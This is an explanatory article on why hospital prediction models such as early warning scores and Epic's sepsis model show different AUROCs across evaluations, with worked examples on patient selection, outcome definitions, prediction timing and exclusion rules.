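# Comparing clinical prediction models across hospitals: patient selection, outcome definitions and data available in real time

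## What does the performance figure of a hospital prediction model measure?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, into an estimated risk. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that a disease is already present, and a prognostic model estimates the chance of a later event, such as death within 30 days. Hospitals use many such models to identify patients at risk of sepsis (organ dysfunction caused by infection), kidney injury, death or readmission. These models run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's measurements, tests, orders, drugs, notes and billing codes. The most familiar are early warning scores, which mostly add up points for abnormal vital signs. In *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, Gerry,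 Bonnici and colleagues (2020) estimate that these scores are used hundreds of millions of times a year.

Researchers usually summarize a hospital prediction model's performance with one or two numbers, most often the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The same model can get quite different results in different evaluations. Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan, after its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Whether a gap like that means a worse model depends on the patients, outcome definition and data used to calculate each figure.

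### One stay, many scores

An invented patient, a man of 70, arrives on a general ward with pneumonia at eight in the evening. A nurse enters his pulse, breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure. A blood sample goes to the laboratory at nine, and the result reaches the record at ten. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, describe what happens next when a model runs live. A new laboratory result or a timer triggers a request. Software extracts the patient's data from the record, converts them into the form the model needs and returns a score, which staff see as an alert or a flag in the chart.

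Models differ a good deal in how often they recalculate a patient's score. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) compared two models that warn when patients on the ward are getting worse. The Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial product, recalculates every 15 minutes. PICTURE, the team's own model at the University of Michigan, recalculates whenever new data arrive. On the 15-minute schedule, the man with pneumonia would have about 72 scores by two the next afternoon. Suppose one of them crossed the hospital's alert threshold at six in the morning, and he moved to intensive care at two that afternoon.

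To evaluate the model, a researcher goes back to these scores and gives each a label, the recorded outcome (present or absent) used to judge whether the prediction was right. Labelling requires a prediction time, when the model produces a score from what is known by then, and a prediction horizon, the period afterwards in which the outcome must occur to count. The same six o'clock alert was correct with a 24-hour horizon but a false alarm with a six-hour one.

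### The measures, worked on ten patients

A cohort is the set of patients or stays that researchers select, using inclusion and exclusion rules, to build or test a model. In the very small cohort below, each patient has a single score and the alert threshold is 40%.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Alert? | Outcome occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | yes |
| B | 70% | yes | yes |
| C | 60% | yes | no |
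| D | 50% | yes | yes |
| E | 40% | yes | no |
| F | 30% | no | no |
| G | 20% | no | yes |
| H | 20% | no | no |
| I | 10% | no | no |
| J | 10% | no | no |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, ties counting half. Four patients had the outcome and six did not, which makes 24 pairs. A and B each outrank all six. D outranks five, losing only to C. G outranks I and J and ties with H, for 2.5. The total is 19.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.81. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a plot of sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. Many papers call the same number the c statistic.)

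The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC. They also reject the idea of an AUROC threshold above which a model is "useful", because the AUROC does not account for the consequences of a missed case or a false alarm.

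Three other common measures depend on the threshold:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: three of four, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged: four of six, or 67%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome: three of five, or 60%.

Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the proportion of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Nobody knows the outcome when the alert fires. A nurse looking at an alert knows that the model has flagged the patient, so the relevant measure is positive predictive value (PPV), the proportion of flagged patients who have the outcome.

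Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies of the outcome. The ten predicted risks in the table add up to 4.0 expected events, and four occurred. Predictions and outcomes also agree within each half of the table. The five highest predictions average 62%, and three of those five patients had the outcome. The five lowest average 18%, and one of those five had it. With larger numbers of patients, researchers plot observed against predicted risk as a smooth curve. They often also report the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predictions have the right spread and below 1 when they are too extreme.

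If every predicted risk is halved, the AUROC is still 0.81, but the model predicts two events where four occurred, and at the 40% threshold it identifies only patient A. An AUROC alone would not reveal these errors, yet fewer than one in five of the 84 validation studies that Gerry and colleagues reviewed assessed calibration. Some scores cannot be checked in this way because they are not probabilities. Cummings and colleagues note that this is true of PICTURE and the Epic index, although both produce numbers on a scale that looks like a probability.

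Net benefit accounts for the harm of false alarms as well as the benefit of correct ones. It is the share of all patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by t/(1−t), where t is the threshold. A threshold of 40% implies that a false alarm does two thirds as much harm as a correct alarm does good. For the ten patients in the table, the net benefit is therefore 3/10 − (2/3 × 2/10), or 0.17. Flagging all ten would give 0, as would flagging none.

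### What changes when the outcome is rarer

Four events in ten patients is a far higher rate than on most wards. We can isolate the effect of frequency by replacing each of the six patients without the outcome with ten identical copies, so that four patients in 64 have it.

| Measure | 4 of 10 have the outcome | 4 of 64 have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% |
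| Specificity | 67% | 67% |
| PPV | 60% | 13% |
| Events expected / observed | 4.0 / 4 | 19.3 / 4 |
| Net benefit at 40% | 0.17 | −0.16 |

The model now produces three true alerts and 20 false ones. It is also no longer well calibrated, and at this threshold using it is worse than using no model. Two other measures, the AUPRC and the Brier score, also depend on how common the outcome is. The AUPRC is the area under a plot of PPV against sensitivity, and it tends to fall as the outcome becomes rarer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and lower values are better. A model that assigns every patient the average risk cannot distinguish between patients, yet its Brier score improves from 0.25 when half of them have the outcome to 0.09 when a tenth do.

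Some researchers conclude that the AUROC misleads when outcomes are rare, and prefer the AUPRC. Van Calster and colleagues disagree because the AUROC measures ranking, and ranking did not get worse in the second column. I think they are convincing on this narrow point. The example supports reporting more than one measure. It is also artificial, since a real hospital with fewer events does not have copies of another hospital's patients. The real hospital's case mix (the distribution of patient characteristics, and so of risk) will differ too, which can change the AUROC, sensitivity and specificity.

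### Whose records, and when

Testing a model on the patients used to develop it overstates its performance the most. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured this effect with data on 20,207 injured patients from the CRASH-2 trial. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, 500 times over, and fitted models with four real predictors of death and ten noise variables. In small samples, the AUROC on the development data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model fitted to the full dataset. The excess came from overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its sample that will not recur.

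Internal validation corrects for this by estimating performance in new patients from the same population. In cross-validation, researchers develop the model on, for example, nine tenths of the data, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat this for each tenth. Bootstrapping estimates the optimism by repeatedly resampling the data, then subtracts it. Many teams simply split their data at random. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this weak and inefficient because in a large dataset the two parts differ only by chance.

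Temporal validation tests the finished model on patients from the same hospital but a different period, usually a later one. It can detect the effects of changes in treatment or recording, but the laboratory, software and many local habits may well be the same. External validation, in the strict sense, tests the finished model on patients from a hospital or setting that did not supply its development data. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, use the term more loosely and count temporal validation as a type of external validation, so researchers who report an "external validation" may have tested the model only at the hospital where it was developed. They also argue that even a good result elsewhere applies only to one population, one set of measurement habits and one period.

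In a retrospective test, researchers run the model over stored records of patients whose outcomes have already happened. This is cheap and can cover a great many stays, but they must reconstruct what the record held at each moment. In a fully prospective test, the software scores patients from live data before anyone knows the outcome. Studies described as prospective often don't do this. Gerry and colleagues counted 25 of 84 validations with prospective data, but suspected that some teams had only decided in advance to use routine records from a later period. In live testing, if staff act on an alert and prevent the event, the researcher may count a good warning as a false alarm. Researchers can avoid this by first running the model with the scores hidden from staff.

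### Five choices behind every figure

A researcher has to settle five things before counting true and false alarms, and existing guidance covers most of them. *Risk-based decision making* (2023), a paper on how to define what a model predicts, requires researchers to specify the population, the care setting, the moment of use, and the outcome with its time horizon. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) recommends questions from PROBAST, a checklist for bias in prediction studies. One of these questions is whether every predictor is available when clinicians would use the model.

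1. Which patients? Exclusion rules decide whether the easy cases are in the comparison. Strike out patients I and J, the two at 10%, and the AUROC in the ten-patient table falls from 0.81 to 0.72. The PPV stays at 60%.
2. Which prediction times? A score at admission and a score an hour before transfer to intensive care are different tasks. In the review by Gerry and colleagues, 55 of the 84 validations used one set of vital signs per patient, usually the first, and 23 used several.
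3. Which outcome definition? This includes the event, the entries in the record that count as evidence for it, and the horizon. Among the same 84 validations, 66 used death and 22 used unplanned admission to intensive care, with some using both. The commonest horizons were 24 hours and the rest of the hospital stay.
4. Which data counted as available? The man with pneumonia gave blood at nine, but no live model could have used the result before ten. ICD codes, the diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases, usually become final only after discharge. A study that feeds them into an earlier prediction risks label leakage, the use of information that reveals the outcome and would not have been available, or useful, at the prediction time.
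5. What is scored? One case can be a whole stay, a day, an hour or a single new measurement.

A model's performance figure also depends on whether it is calculated per data update or per hospital stay. Cummings and colleagues reported PICTURE's results both ways for the same 33,472 stays. The AUROC was 0.821 when they scored every update and counted it as positive if the patient deteriorated within 24 hours. It was 0.846 when they took each stay's highest score before any event and counted the stay as positive if the patient ever deteriorated. Moving from updates to stays also raised the share of positive cases from 1.01% to 3.99% and the AUPRC from 0.099 to 0.326. A stay's highest score reaches the threshold only if at least one alert would have fired, so sensitivity per stay is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged at least once before the event. Scoring by update gives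 more weight to patients with long stays and frequent measurements. It also treats repeated scores from one patient as independent, a limitation that *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* acknowledges in its own analysis.

The dependence on these choices is there in the definition of the AUROC. Write h for the model, X₁ for the data of a random case with the outcome and X₀ for those of a random case without it:

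AUROC = P(h(X₁) > h(X₀)) + ½ P(h(X₁) = h(X₀))

The model determines only h. The distributions of X₁ and X₀ depend on the hospital's patients and the five choices, so changing the patients or any of the choices can change the result while h stays fixed. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) accordingly defines sensitivity, PPV and the AUROC as quantities "in the target population". AUROCs in the early warning score literature ranged from 0.55 to 0.96. Gerry and colleagues did not pool them because the outcomes and horizons differed too much and too few studies had compared scores directly.

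## Why did one sepsis model score 0.63 in Michigan after its developer reported 0.76 to 0.83?

Epic Systems makes the medical record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan press release *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals could run Epic's sepsis model inside that software. Version 1 was a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, converts the total into a probability and keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by June 2021, when Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the evaluation in which the model scored 0.63.

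### The Michigan evaluation

The team reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. With each stay counted once, the AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so sampling error does not explain the gap from 0.76, the developer's lowest reported figure.

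Singh and colleagues counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The score reached 6 in 6,971 stays (18%), and 843 of those patients had sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). At this threshold, specificity was 83% and PPV was 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 assessments to find one case, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. The team also found that the model was poorly calibrated.

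Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 60% still received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. These are the patients who might have received antibiotics sooner because of an alert.

### What Epic had measured

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) records Epic's own result as a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, with no single estimate. The development data also came from three health systems. If these were the same three, the range came from an internal validation, as *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

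The two evaluations also defined sepsis differently. According to Singh, Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. The Michigan team counted cases that met either of two definitions. The first was the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The second required a diagnosis code for sepsis, plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours of one another.

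Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician responded to it, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh objected that a model developed this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it, and clinicians miss some cases.

The Michigan team also removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened, which can change the results a great deal. Suppose this time that the doctor treating the man with pneumonia orders antibiotics at midnight. Wong and colleagues note that antibiotics were among the predictors in version 1, so the order itself could raise his score from 4 to 9. A researcher who uses his highest score from the whole stay would count a successful alert, while one who drops every score after midnight would be left with the 4 and count a miss.

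Epic's range came from other hospitals, so the drop to 0.63 that the press release attributes to this removal is not a before-and-after comparison on the same patients. Outside accounts of Epic's method also differ somewhat. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) states that Epic used lactic acid values to classify sepsis, while Singh mentions billing codes.

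### Epic's reply

The journal published the Michigan study with a commentary, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* by Habib, Lin and Grant (2021). Epic disputed the study's conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation, a spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives" and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Epic also objected that the Michigan team had set a low alert threshold, which would likely produce more false positives.

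The threshold objection is valid for false alarms but not for the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts and could only have increased the share of cases missed. Ostermayer and colleagues also report that Epic recommended a threshold of 6 to their hospitals in Houston. The mortality result is about whether patients did better where staff had the alerts, which is a separate question, and as an association it cannot show that the alerts were the reason.

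In the press release, Singh said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." He considered Epic's definition imprecise, and not the one that matters to a health system or its patients. For an early warning system, his argument is stronger, because a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics learns little from an alert about sepsis.

### Version 1 at other hospitals

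An earlier evaluation used a method more like Epic's and got a result closer to Epic's. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) covered 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals, and one of the team worked for Epic. They counted a stay as sepsis if it had any of a set of ICD-10 codes, and got an AUROC of 0.73. These codes don't record when sepsis began, and the paper describes no cut-off for late scores. Some scores were late, with the model typically reaching the alert threshold seven hours after staff had drawn the first blood sample for lactate, a test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

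The PPV was 44% in Colorado and 12% in Michigan. Much of that difference arises because sepsis was more common in Colorado, where 18% of stays met the definition used, than in Michigan, where the rate was 7%. The published Colorado figures, including a sensitivity of 66%, imply a specificity of about 81%. At Michigan's sepsis rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 20%.

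*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that another evaluation with ICD-10 codes, by Cull and colleagues in 2023, reached 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments in Houston. They used Sepsis-3, the 2016 definition of sepsis, which researchers usually approximate in records by a two-point rise in an organ-failure score called SOFA, together with orders for cultures and antibiotics. The paper gives no AUROC. The alert's reported sensitivity was 41.5% over the whole encounter and 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of the alert. The second figure is generous because the team moved 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but outside the six hours, into the group without sepsis. The 550 timely alerts covered 10% of all 5,433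 sepsis cases. The alert also appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, so the Houston team measured displayed alerts rather than the scores measured in Michigan.

Patel and colleagues pooled the external results for version 1 and got 0.65. That result is only partly independent of the Michigan figure, because one of the three pooled studies is the 2021 evaluation itself and another used Michigan patients from overlapping years. The second study found 0.62 overall and 0.47 for predictions made before treatment. The third supplied nine of the eleven sites, all in one hospital network. The model did worse in that network's hospitals with more sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The pool does not include the Colorado result or the 0.83 from Cull and colleagues.

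### The current version

In 2022 Epic released version 2, a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic counted 95 organizations with 731 hospitals using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still using version 1. The 2021 figures are therefore out of date for Epic's current product but still relevant to hospitals using version 1.

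Wong and colleagues tested both versions of Epic's model on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria and excluded every score after onset. Version 2, retrained at each site, had an AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Version 1 did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time one outside result was below the developer's range, one was within it and two were above it.

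Michigan's scores of 0.63 and 0.82 come from different groups of patients, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the model improved. The 2021 cohort consisted of admitted patients, while the new one also includes people who only visited the emergency department. The new study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result, because version 2 gives unreliable scores at that stage. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so at the threshold where the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, it caught about 42% of the total. Staff could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated accuracy, though sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

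Dutta and colleagues avoided this last problem by hiding the scores from staff. They retrained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the north-eastern US, and tested it on 198,494 encounters under three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 with criteria based on SEP-1, Medicare's quality measure for sepsis, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and hardly any of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC with Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

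The lowest result for version 2 comes from scoring each prediction instead of each hospital stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction with an eight-hour horizon, and the PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%.

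Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-stay method overstates the model's performance. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays were short (the median was under five hours), which left little time for false alarms. Their per-prediction figure puts the model at a disadvantage. They calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which removed any benefit from scoring patients higher in the early hours, when most of the sepsis occurred. Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 for single predictions over the same horizon, but they used a retrained model and apparently pooled all hours.

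| Evaluation | Version | Cohort | Outcome | Unit scored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | 1 | 8,206 stays, five Colorado hospitals | ICD-10 codes | Stay | 0.73 |
| Singh's team, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 stays, Michigan | CDC criteria and codes with clinical signs | Stay | 0.63 |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | 1 | 145,885 encounters, two Houston emergency departments | Sepsis-3 | Encounter | Not given |
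| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 227,091 encounters, four health systems | Sepsis-3 | Encounter | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, retrained | Same encounters | Sepsis-3 | Encounter | 0.82–0.92 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, retrained | Same encounters | Sepsis-3 within 4 hours | Prediction | 0.75–0.86 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, retrained | 198,494 encounters, nine hospitals | SEP-1 criteria | Encounter | 0.94 |
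| Dutta and colleagues | 2, retrained | Same encounters | Sepsis-3 | Encounter | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, retrained | Same encounters | CDC criteria | Encounter | 0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, retrained | Same encounters | Sepsis-3 within 8 hours | Prediction | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not retrained | 31,951 stays, three Boston-area hospitals | Sepsis-3 | Stay | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not retrained | Same stays | Sepsis-3 within 8 hours | Prediction | 0.62 |

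Version 2 still produces many false alarms despite a good AUROC. Wong and colleagues found a PPV of 13% to 26% per encounter at the thresholds where the model caught 60% of cases. The score needed to reach that sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so one hospital's threshold may not suit another.

### Why the gap cannot be divided up

The hospitals, the years, the definition of sepsis, the time of onset and probably the choice of which scores to count all differed between Epic's evaluation of version 1 and Michigan's. To measure how much each difference contributed to the gap in results, a researcher would have to change them one at a time. For example, they could label the 38,455 Michigan stays by their billing codes, then include the scores after onset, and see how far the result rises from 0.63. None of the evaluations in the table does this. Even then, the contribution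 of each difference would depend on the order of the changes. Billing codes don't record when sepsis began, so excluding scores after onset requires another source for the time of onset, and the definition and timing can't be varied independently.

Later studies show how large such effects can be. Epic's range was 0.13 to 0.20 above the Michigan figure. Changing only the definition shifted version 2's AUROC by 0.09 at Mass General Brigham, and changing the unit scored shifted it by 0.24 in the Boston-area study. Version 1's AUROC varied by 0.19 between four health systems that all used the same definition. Any of these effects could account for a large part of the gap, and two of them could account for all of it. But they were measured at other hospitals, and two of the three involve version 2, a different model, so they can't be subtracted from the difference between Epic and Michigan. Even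 the direction of the definition's effect is uncertain, because Dutta and colleagues describe the 2021 Michigan definition as based on SEP-1, and in their own data the SEP-1 criteria gave the highest AUROC of the three definitions.

The results for version 1 partly fit Singh's explanation. The two evaluations that relied on billing codes reported 0.73 and 0.83, both well above 0.63. But at one of the four health systems in the 2026 study, version 1 reached 0.84 under Sepsis-3 with the late scores removed, slightly above Epic's original range. A clinical definition and a strict cut-off do not by themselves produce a low figure, so the choice of patients and hospitals probably mattered in Michigan too.

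## How does the choice of patients change the figure?

An exclusion rule can shift a model's AUROC by more than 0.1 even when the model and every patient's risk stay the same. In an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, a perfectly calibrated model gives 800 patients a 1% risk of death, 150 a 10% risk and 50 a 40% risk, and exactly those shares of each group die.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths | Survivors |
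|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 792 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 43 | 957 |

Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 43 × 957 = 41,151 pairs. The 20 patients who died in the 40% group rank above the 927 survivors in the other two groups and tie with the 30 in their own. Each tie counts as half a pair, so these patients contribute 20 × 927 + ½ × 20 × 30 = 18,840. The 15 in the 10% group contribute 15 × 792 + ½ × 15 × 135 = 12,892.5. The eight in the 1% group rank above no survivors, but their ties contribute ½ × 8 × 792 = 3,168. The total is 34,900.5 out of 41,151, an AUROC of 0.848.

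If the researcher drops the 800 low-risk patients, 35 deaths and 165 survivors remain, which make 5,775 pairs. The 40% group contributes 20 × 135 + 300 = 3,000, and the 10% group contributes only its ties, 1,012.5. The AUROC is 4,012.5 out of 5,775, or 0.695. Most of the discarded pairs were easy to rank, and the model had ranked 87% of them correctly, counting ties as half.

Staff would notice no difference, because an alert at the 40% threshold flags the same 50 patients in both cohorts. Of these, 20 die, so the PPV is 40% in both. Excluding the 1% group raises sensitivity from 47% to 57%, because its eight deaths no longer count as missed, and lowers specificity from 97% to 82%.

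For a perfectly calibrated model, the AUROC depends only on how risk is distributed in the cohort. Draw two patients at random, with risks R and R′, from a cohort whose average risk is μ. Then

AUROC = E[R(1 − R′)w] / (μ(1 − μ))

where E is the average over all such draws, and w is 1 if R is greater than R′, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. R(1 − R′) is the chance that the first patient dies and the second survives. If every patient has the same risk, the result is 0.5, however accurate the model.

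A wider spread of risk generally raises the AUROC, but adding low-risk patients can lower it. If there were 8,000 patients at 1% risk instead of 800, the AUROC of the invented model would fall to 0.643, because 80 of the 115 deaths would then occur in that group, whose members the model can't tell apart.

The effect of spread appears in real data. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an analysis by Pennells and colleagues, who tested a heart disease model in several studies. The model's AUROC was about 0.05 higher for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages.

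A model can also rank patients less accurately at a new hospital because its weights are wrong there. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* examined a statistical test for differences between two populations that uses only the change in AUROC. The test was positive when only the case mix differed. It was negative when the predictors had become weaker but the new patients were more varied, because the two effects offset each other. An unchanged AUROC at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model still works as well as before.

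### Common exclusion rules

*Reproducibility in critical care* (2017) illustrates the effect of exclusion rules using data from real patients. Johnson, Pollard and Mark rebuilt the cohorts of 28 published studies that used MIMIC, a public database of de-identified records from one Boston hospital, to predict death. They then trained the same kind of model on each cohort, using the same measurements. The table covers six of these cohorts, all with a 24-hour data window and death in hospital as the outcome.

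| Main restriction | Patients | Died | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged over 15 | 28,795 | 12.7% | 0.907 |
| First intensive care stay, at least 24 hours, severity score available | 21,738 | 12.3% | 0.888 |
| Aged over 18, at least 24 hours, five kinds of data present | 17,545 | 15.0% | 0.880 |
| No missing data | 20,961 | 17.9% | 0.866 |
| Sepsis only, no missing data | 2,251 | 39.6% | 0.790 |
| Codes for bleeding around the brain | 350 | 24.9% | 0.893 |

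In the first five rows, the AUROC falls as the rules get stricter and the patients sicker. The last row is an exception, perhaps because the measurements include level of consciousness, which is a good guide to survival after a brain bleed. That row's figure is also the least certain, because it is based on only 350 patients. Johnson and colleagues fitted a new model to each cohort, so the differences reflect the amount of training data as well as the patients.

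Restricting a study to intensive care, or to the sickest patients within it, usually lowers the AUROC because it removes people who were obviously going to survive. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* tested a score that predicts death among intensive care patients and found its lowest AUROC, 0.70, in those on invasive ventilation. Emergency department studies often restrict their patients too. The review *The effectiveness of physiologically based early warning or track and trigger systems* found that 12 of 36 validation studies included only patients in certain triage categories.

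Removing the sickest patients can lower the AUROC too, because it cuts off the high end of the severity range. *The most commonly used disease severity scores are inappropriate for risk stratification* tested several scores in emergency patients with sepsis. The scores performed poorly in older patients, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.64, and worse when older patients with acute organ dysfunction were excluded, with AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.59.

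A minimum length of stay excludes both patients who are well enough to leave quickly and patients who die soon after admission. Excluding either group tends to lower the AUROC if the model had ranked those patients correctly. But some early deaths happen before staff have measured much, and a model may well miss them, in which case excluding them raises the AUROC.

Requiring complete data can also raise or lower the figure. Staff order more tests for patients who worry them, so patients with a full set of results tend to be sicker and more alike, which can lower it. But the requirement also excludes patients whose missing values would have to be filled in, which can raise it. In the SMS-ICU evaluation, these effects were small or canceled out, and the AUROC with complete records only was 0.76, comparable to the main result.

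Many studies keep one admission per patient, often the first, so that people with many stays don't dominate the results. For a model that predicts readmission, this removes many admissions of the people most likely to come back. It also narrows the range of one of the most useful predictors, the number of previous admissions, so the AUROC will probably fall.

The effect of excluding patients on comfort care, where staff no longer try to prolong life, is harder to predict. Some of these patients are plainly dying and a model ranks them correctly, so leaving them out makes it look worse. Others die because of a decision that their vital signs and blood tests don't reveal, and excluding them makes the model look better. Two studies tested related exclusions. *Evaluation of Pneumonia Severity and Acute Physiology Scores to Predict ICU Admission* covered influenza patients, 71 of whom died. Removing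 the 36 who died outside intensive care, in case they had do-not-resuscitate orders, raised the AUROC slightly for most scores. In the study of emergency patients with sepsis, excluding people with such orders made no difference.

### Rules that depend on later events

Software at the bedside can't apply an exclusion rule that depends on how the stay will end. Albu and colleagues therefore advise researchers never to define a cohort with data recorded after the prediction. One of their examples is a model that runs throughout the hospital stay but is tested on a cohort that excludes everyone who died.

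The MIMIC studies that Johnson and colleagues reviewed used both kinds of rule, sometimes side by side.

| Rule in a MIMIC study | Could software apply it 24 hours into intensive care? |
|---|---|
| Aged over 18 | Yes |
| First stay in intensive care | Yes |
| Stay of at least 24 hours | Yes, but not earlier |
| Only one intensive care stay during the admission | No |
| Stay of no more than 500 hours | No |
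| No eventual brain death | No |
| ICD code for acute kidney failure | No, because coding usually follows discharge |
| Alive at hospital discharge | No, but valid for a score at discharge |

Selecting each patient's first intensive care stay depends on the patient's past, but selecting patients with only one stay requires knowing that they won't return later. The two criteria look almost the same in a methods section.

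Suppose the eight patients who died in the 1% group of the three-group hospital all died within six hours of arrival. Excluding deaths in the first six hours would raise the AUROC from 0.848 to 0.947. In live use, however, the model would still put those eight patients at 1% risk, and staff would get no warning.

If the early deaths were instead ten of the 20 deaths in the 40% group, the same rule would lower the AUROC to 0.807. It would also lower the PPV from 40% to 25%, because only ten of the remaining 40 flagged patients die. Dropping the 800 low-risk patients did not change the PPV because that rule selected patients by predicted risk. A rule that selects by outcome changes the death rate among patients with the same score, so it affects calibration and PPV as well.

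This problem also occurs in very large studies. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* compared two versions of a British early warning score in 251,266 admissions. The researchers excluded patients who went home alive on the day they arrived, but a nurse taking the first set of vital signs doesn't yet know who those patients are. The exclusion also removes only survivors, so the death rate in the study is higher than among all the patients nurses score on arrival.

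Albu and colleagues suggest two ways to study a narrower group of patients without using information from after the prediction. For a model meant for heart patients, researchers can select people by the reason for admission or by diagnosis codes from earlier stays. They can also start making predictions only when a patient reaches the cardiology ward.

### Rebuilding cohorts from published descriptions

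Readers can judge an exclusion rule only if they know what it was. Johnson and colleagues tested whether a published description is enough to recover the cohort. They found 28 suitable studies, which reported 38 experiments, and applied each study's stated rules to MIMIC-III, then the current version of the database. They also removed stays under four hours and records that no study could sensibly use, such as organ donor accounts.

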